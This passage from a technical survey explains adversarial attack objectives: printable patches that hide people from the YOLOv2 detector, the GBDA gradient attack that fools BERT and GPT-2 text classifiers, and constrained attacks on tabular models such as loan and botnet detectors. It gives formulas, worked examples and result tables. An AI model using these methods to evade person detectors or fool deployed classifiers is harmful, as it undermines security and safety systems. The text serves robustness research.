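where p runs over the pixels of the pattern. Suppose the palette contains only a dark red, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), and a light grey, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. A bright red pixel, (1.0, 0.1, 0.1), is 0.3 from the dark red and 1.14 from the grey, so it adds 0.3 to the score. The gradient pulls it towards the dark red and ignores the grey. Sharif and colleagues multiply the distances instead of taking the smallest, which gives 0.3 × 1.14 = 0.34. Both versions are zero for a colour in the palette.

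Total variation here applies to the printed pattern itself, not to its difference from an original image:

$$R_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_{p} \sqrt{h_p^2 + v_p^2}$$

where h_p and v_p are the differences between pixel p and the next pixel along its row and down its column. A pixel that differs by 3 levels from one neighbour and by 4 from the other adds 5. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain that printers and cameras handle fine noise badly, so smooth transitions are safer. NPS does not prevent such noise. A fine checkerboard of dark red and light grey has a score of zero, but from a distance a camera blends it into a single colour. Total variation has the opposite gap, because it is zero for a uniform bright red that the printer cannot produce.

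Thys and colleagues use both terms to train a patch, about 40 cm square, that makes the object detector YOLOv2 miss the person holding it. The detector proposes many boxes per image and gives each an objectness score, the probability that it contains an object. The attack minimises

$$L = \alpha R_{\mathrm{nps}} + \beta R_{\mathrm{tv}} + L_{\mathrm{obj}}$$

where L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. In the notation of the general objective, A is −L_obj, and α and β are the weights of two auxiliary terms. Thys and colleagues set both weights by trial. The patch has no budget, and unlike IAP's it does not have to be inconspicuous.

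They also tried two other attack losses. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected with each patch pasted into test photographs.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Trained to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Trained to lower the objectness score | 26.5% |

The choice of attack loss matters a lot. The printing terms may matter too, but Thys and colleagues report no run without them. They tested the printed patch only on video and judged that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right position.

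### Averaging over viewpoints

A printed patch also has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Thys and colleagues therefore alter the patch at random before pasting it into each training image. They rotate it by up to 20 degrees, change its size, brightness and contrast, and add noise. This is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which, as they recount, Athalye and colleagues used in 2017 to optimise the texture of a 3D-printed object. With t for a random transformation, the objective is

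$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[A(t(x+\delta))\big]$$

Suppose one pattern gives an attack loss of 10 from the front and 0 from the side, and another gives 6 from both. Maximizing the loss from the front view alone selects the first pattern. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximizes the average loss over both views, so it selects the second pattern, which averages 6 rather than 5.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) changes the conditions under which the attack measures the model's error and has no weight that could be set to zero, so it is not an auxiliary term. The non-printability score (NPS) and total variation are auxiliary terms because they measure something other than the error. They depend only on the patch, so their values are the same from every viewpoint.

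The average can also include a simulation of the printer. This helps against systems that identify which printer produced a document, because printing an altered document adds new traces of the printer and can undo the attack. In one such attack, two generative networks trained to imitate printing and scanning raised the success rate well above the baselines. The same approach produced perturbations that still worked against a licence-plate detector after being printed and rephotographed with a phone.

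### Tests of the printing terms

Bagley and colleagues run one of the few tests of NPS, using the same detector and photographs as Thys and colleagues. They measure average precision, a summary of detection accuracy, so a lower value means a stronger patch.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 92.2% |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 25.0% |
| Same method without NPS | 44.6% |
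| Superpixel patch, 4,000 regions | 22.2% |
| Superpixel patch, 3,600 regions | 16.3% |

Surprisingly, the patch trained without NPS was much weaker than the one trained with it. The test involved no printing, and removing a penalty gives the optimisation more freedom, so the patch without NPS should have been at least as strong. But the test compared only one patch of each kind, and Bagley and colleagues apparently trained the weaker one themselves and took the other from the original work. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain some or all of the gap.

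They also trained many patches with and without the total variation term, and the two groups had nearly the same average digital performance. But all of these patches were already smoothed in another way, so there was less left for the term to smooth.

The other smoothing method uses superpixels, which are regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. At every training step, it divides the patch into superpixels and gives each one its average colour. Each pixel then receives the average gradient of its region. If the four pixels in a region have gradients of 4, −4, 3 and 1, each receives 1. This prevents fine noise inside a region, which a total variation penalty only discourages. The two superpixel patches in the table come from a sweep over many settings, so selection may account for part of their lead.

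For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The superpixel patches beat the older patch at most distances and angles, though the results were erratic. With real people, both kinds of patch failed in most cases where the person moved or turned. The physical results against detectors not used in training were too poor for the researchers to report.

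Bagley and colleagues left the non-printability score (NPS) out of their own patches because they displayed them on a screen, which uses no ink. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) omits it for the same reason. These physical tests therefore cannot show whether NPS serves its purpose of helping a patch survive printing.

### Making word choice differentiable

An attack cannot change text in small steps, because there are no intermediate values between tokens. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) optimise probabilities over tokens instead. Their attack, GBDA, keeps a table of scores Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the attack adjusts the scores until texts drawn from those probabilities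 fool the model.

Drawing a token is still an abrupt choice, so during optimisation GBDA replaces it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. This adds random noise g to the scores in a row, divides by a temperature T and applies the softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{e^{(\Theta_j+g_j)/T}}{\sum_v e^{(\Theta_v+g_v)/T}}$$

Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. The sums are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3. At T = 1, the words get weights of 0.387, 0.578 and 0.035. At T = 0.1, the second word gets 0.98, which nearly selects that word alone. The model receives the weighted average of the three word vectors, and every operation is smooth, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for the scores.

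At the start, the original token at each position has a score of 12 or 15, and all other tokens have a score of 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 76% or 98%.

### Fluency and meaning

The full objective has two auxiliary terms:

$$\min_\Theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,(1 - S(x,\tilde\pi))\big]$$

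Here ℓ is a hinge on the logits, much like Carlini–Wagner's. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how unlikely each token is under a language model, given the preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6 and one with 0.0001 adds 9.2, so the term penalizes words that do not fit the context.

S is BERTScore, a measure of shared meaning. For each token in the original text, it finds the most similar token in the new text by comparing vectors that reflect context. It then averages these similarities, giving rare words more weight. If three tokens have best matches of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, S is 0.76, and the penalty, 1 − S, is 0.24 before it is multiplied by its own weight in the loss.

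Guo and colleagues set λ_lm to 1 and chose λ_sim between 20 and 200 using separate data. NLL is a sum over tokens and S is an average, so the balance also depends on the length of the text. At the same weights, replacing one word in a long review adds a much smaller similarity penalty than replacing one in a headline.

The table shows results for four classification tasks. The similarity scores come from a different network than the one in the objective, so the attack did not directly optimise them.

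| Task | BERT accuracy, before / after | Similarity | GPT-2 accuracy, before / after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1 / 2.5% | 0.82 | 94.8 / 6.6% | 0.90 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 99.2 / 7.1% | 0.80 | 99.2 / 5.2% | 0.91 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.3 / 4.7% | 0.92 | 97.8 / 2.9% | 0.94 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.0 / 3.0% | 0.92 | 93.8 / 7.6% | 0.98 |

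For each input, the attack draws up to 100 texts and stops when the model misclassifies one. A single draw would succeed less often.

Guo and colleagues also optimised texts on GPT-2 and tested them on BERT classifiers, with up to 1,000 draws each. A larger λ_sim made the changes less aggressive, but the attack then needed more draws to reach the same success. They show the effect of the fluency term only through examples, in which texts optimised without it fooled the model but contained word fragments and nonsense.

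High similarity does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model judges how two statements about pesticide limits relate. The attack changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the model's answer changes from contradiction to entailment (the second statement follows from the first). But the edit removes the denial that caused the contradiction, so "contradiction" is probably no longer the right answer. Guo and colleagues also warn that inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

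Other text attacks use hard limits instead of penalties. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes a setup in which the attack accepts a replacement only if it has the same part of speech as the original token, and if its similarity to that token and the BERTScore of the whole sentence are both at least 0.9. A replacement that meets these limits can still change the sentence's meaning.

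GBDA's loss terms do not ensure that the chosen tokens stay the same when they are converted to text and split into tokens again. For example, the attack may choose "jui" and "cy", which form "juicy", but the model splits that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they calculated their results after converting the tokens to text and back.

### Rules between features as penalties

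Banks, hospitals and network operators often store data in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 13 of 19 gradient-based attacks on such data were adapted from image attacks, usually with an added penalty or projection. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give a general recipe for the penalty:

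| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a is one of several values | Distance to the nearest value |
| Two rules must both hold | Sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller penalty |

Their attack, C-PGD, subtracts the sum of all penalties from the attack loss and otherwise follows PGD. Every penalty has a weight of 1.

Suppose the number of open accounts, a, cannot exceed the total number of accounts, b. With 9 open accounts out of 10, the penalty is zero. If the attack loss has a gradient of 0.3 for a and −0.1 for b, a sign step of size 1 gives 10 open accounts out of 9, which breaks the rule and raises the penalty to 1. The penalty's gradient is now +1 for a and −1 for b. With a penalty weight of 1, the combined gradient is −0.7 for a and 0.9 for b, so the next step returns to 9 out of 10. The attack keeps alternating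 between these two points, and the final result is valid only if the number of steps is even. Raising the weight does not help, and with a weight below 0.1 the attack would never reverse direction.

The multipliers of Nishad and colleagues let an attack settle at a limit instead of jumping back and forth across it. For the rule a ≤ b, with multiplier μ and penalty strength ρ, the push against breaking the rule is max(0, μ + ρ(a − b)). If μ is 0.2 and ρ is 1, the push begins when a is still 0.2 below the limit and grows gradually. They looked for a single perturbation that works on many inputs, and counted a success only if the result followed every rule. Their success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the best competitor's, depending on the dataset.

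Equations are harder to satisfy than inequalities. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly payment of $332.14. If the attack raises the loan to $11,000, the payment must become $365.36. A penalty moves the payment towards that figure, but the payment rarely reaches it exactly.

### How often the results are valid

Simonetto and colleagues tested neural networks on loan applications and on network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. The traffic data have 360 rules relating their features. Their other attack, MoEvA2, uses no gradients and instead evolves a population of candidates, with misclassification, distance and validity as three separate goals.

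| Data | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, then a solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | C-PGD | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

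PGD fooled the botnet detector every time, but none of the traffic it generated could exist in practice. On the loan data, C-PGD produced inputs that were both valid and misclassified in only 9.9% of cases. Its separate rates for validity and misclassification would give 13.6% if the two were independent, so the goals seem to conflict.

The same group improved the optimisation in a later attack, CAPGD, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, introduced. It keeps the penalties and adds momentum, a step size that shrinks when progress stalls, and a second run from a random starting point. After every step, it also repairs features that an equation determines, for instance by recalculating the monthly payment from the other loan details. (The formula for C-PGD already includes a repair step, although the 2024 paper presents it as new.)

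The next table gives robust accuracy, counting any invalid result as a failed attack. The last two columns show CAPGD without one of its parts.

| Data and model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | No repair | No adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 34.6% |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 42.3% |
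| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Repair made a difference only on the loan data, probably because of equations like the one for the monthly payment. On the phishing and hospital data, the adaptive step size mattered far more. C-PGD and CAPGD use the same penalties, so C-PGD's poor results were largely a failure of optimisation. No version of CAPGD leaves out the penalties, so their contribution remains unknown.

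CAPGD failed on the botnet data for all five architectures, but the evolutionary attack reduced TabNet's accuracy there to zero, so CAPGD's failure does not show that a model is robust. Simonetto and colleagues therefore recommend running CAPGD first and using the slower evolutionary attack only on the inputs where CAPGD fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies both attacks to newer models that are pretrained for use on many different tables.

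Some evaluations report how much the adversarial examples break the rules, rather than how many are valid. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) compares PGD, C-PGD and CAPGD with a new method that moves examples closer to satisfying the rules. Its examples broke the rules about a tenth as much as those of the nearest competitor and fooled the model about as often as PGD's. A small violation can still make an input invalid if the receiving system checks the rule exactly.

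### Projection onto the rules

Repair recalculates individual features, while projection uses a solver to search for a nearby input that satisfies all the rules together. Any solution it finds is valid, but the solver doesn't take the model into account, so the model may classify the new input correctly. When Simonetto and colleagues ran a solver after PGD, this happened in some cases, and in others the solver found no valid input within the budget.

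Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, improved projection by leaving the solver less to change. Their attack first derives rules from the training data. It then runs a version of PGD that scales each step to the feature's range, keeps integer features as integers and can limit how many features change. Finally, a solver adjusts as few features as possible until the input satisfies the rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses the same sequence to test a different class of models.

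Projection raised the share of CaFA's results that were both valid and misclassified from 77.7% to 87.6% on a dataset of phishing websites, with a simple set of derived rules. For a tuned version of PGD, it raised the share from 3.3% to 67.1%. But those rules were easy to satisfy. On a dataset of bank customers, rules of the same kind caught only 7.9% of the records that researchers had deliberately made invalid.

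For their main tests, Ben-Tov and colleagues used about 5,000 stricter rules, each listing conditions that cannot all hold at once. On the bank data, these rules caught 75.1% of the invalid records but also rejected 11.7% of the genuine ones. When attacking standard neural networks, CaFA produced more records that were both valid and misclassified than C-PGD and MoEvA2 did on all three datasets.

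The success rate depends strongly on how strict the rules are. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time with a weak set of rules and about 30% with a much better one. Success rates from papers with different rules are therefore hard to compare, and a weak set can make a model look more vulnerable than it is.

Projection also guarantees only the rules given to the attack. When Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn their results back into working web pages, projection onto the derived rules gave no improvement over limiting the number of changed features. The rules did not include subtle dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page.
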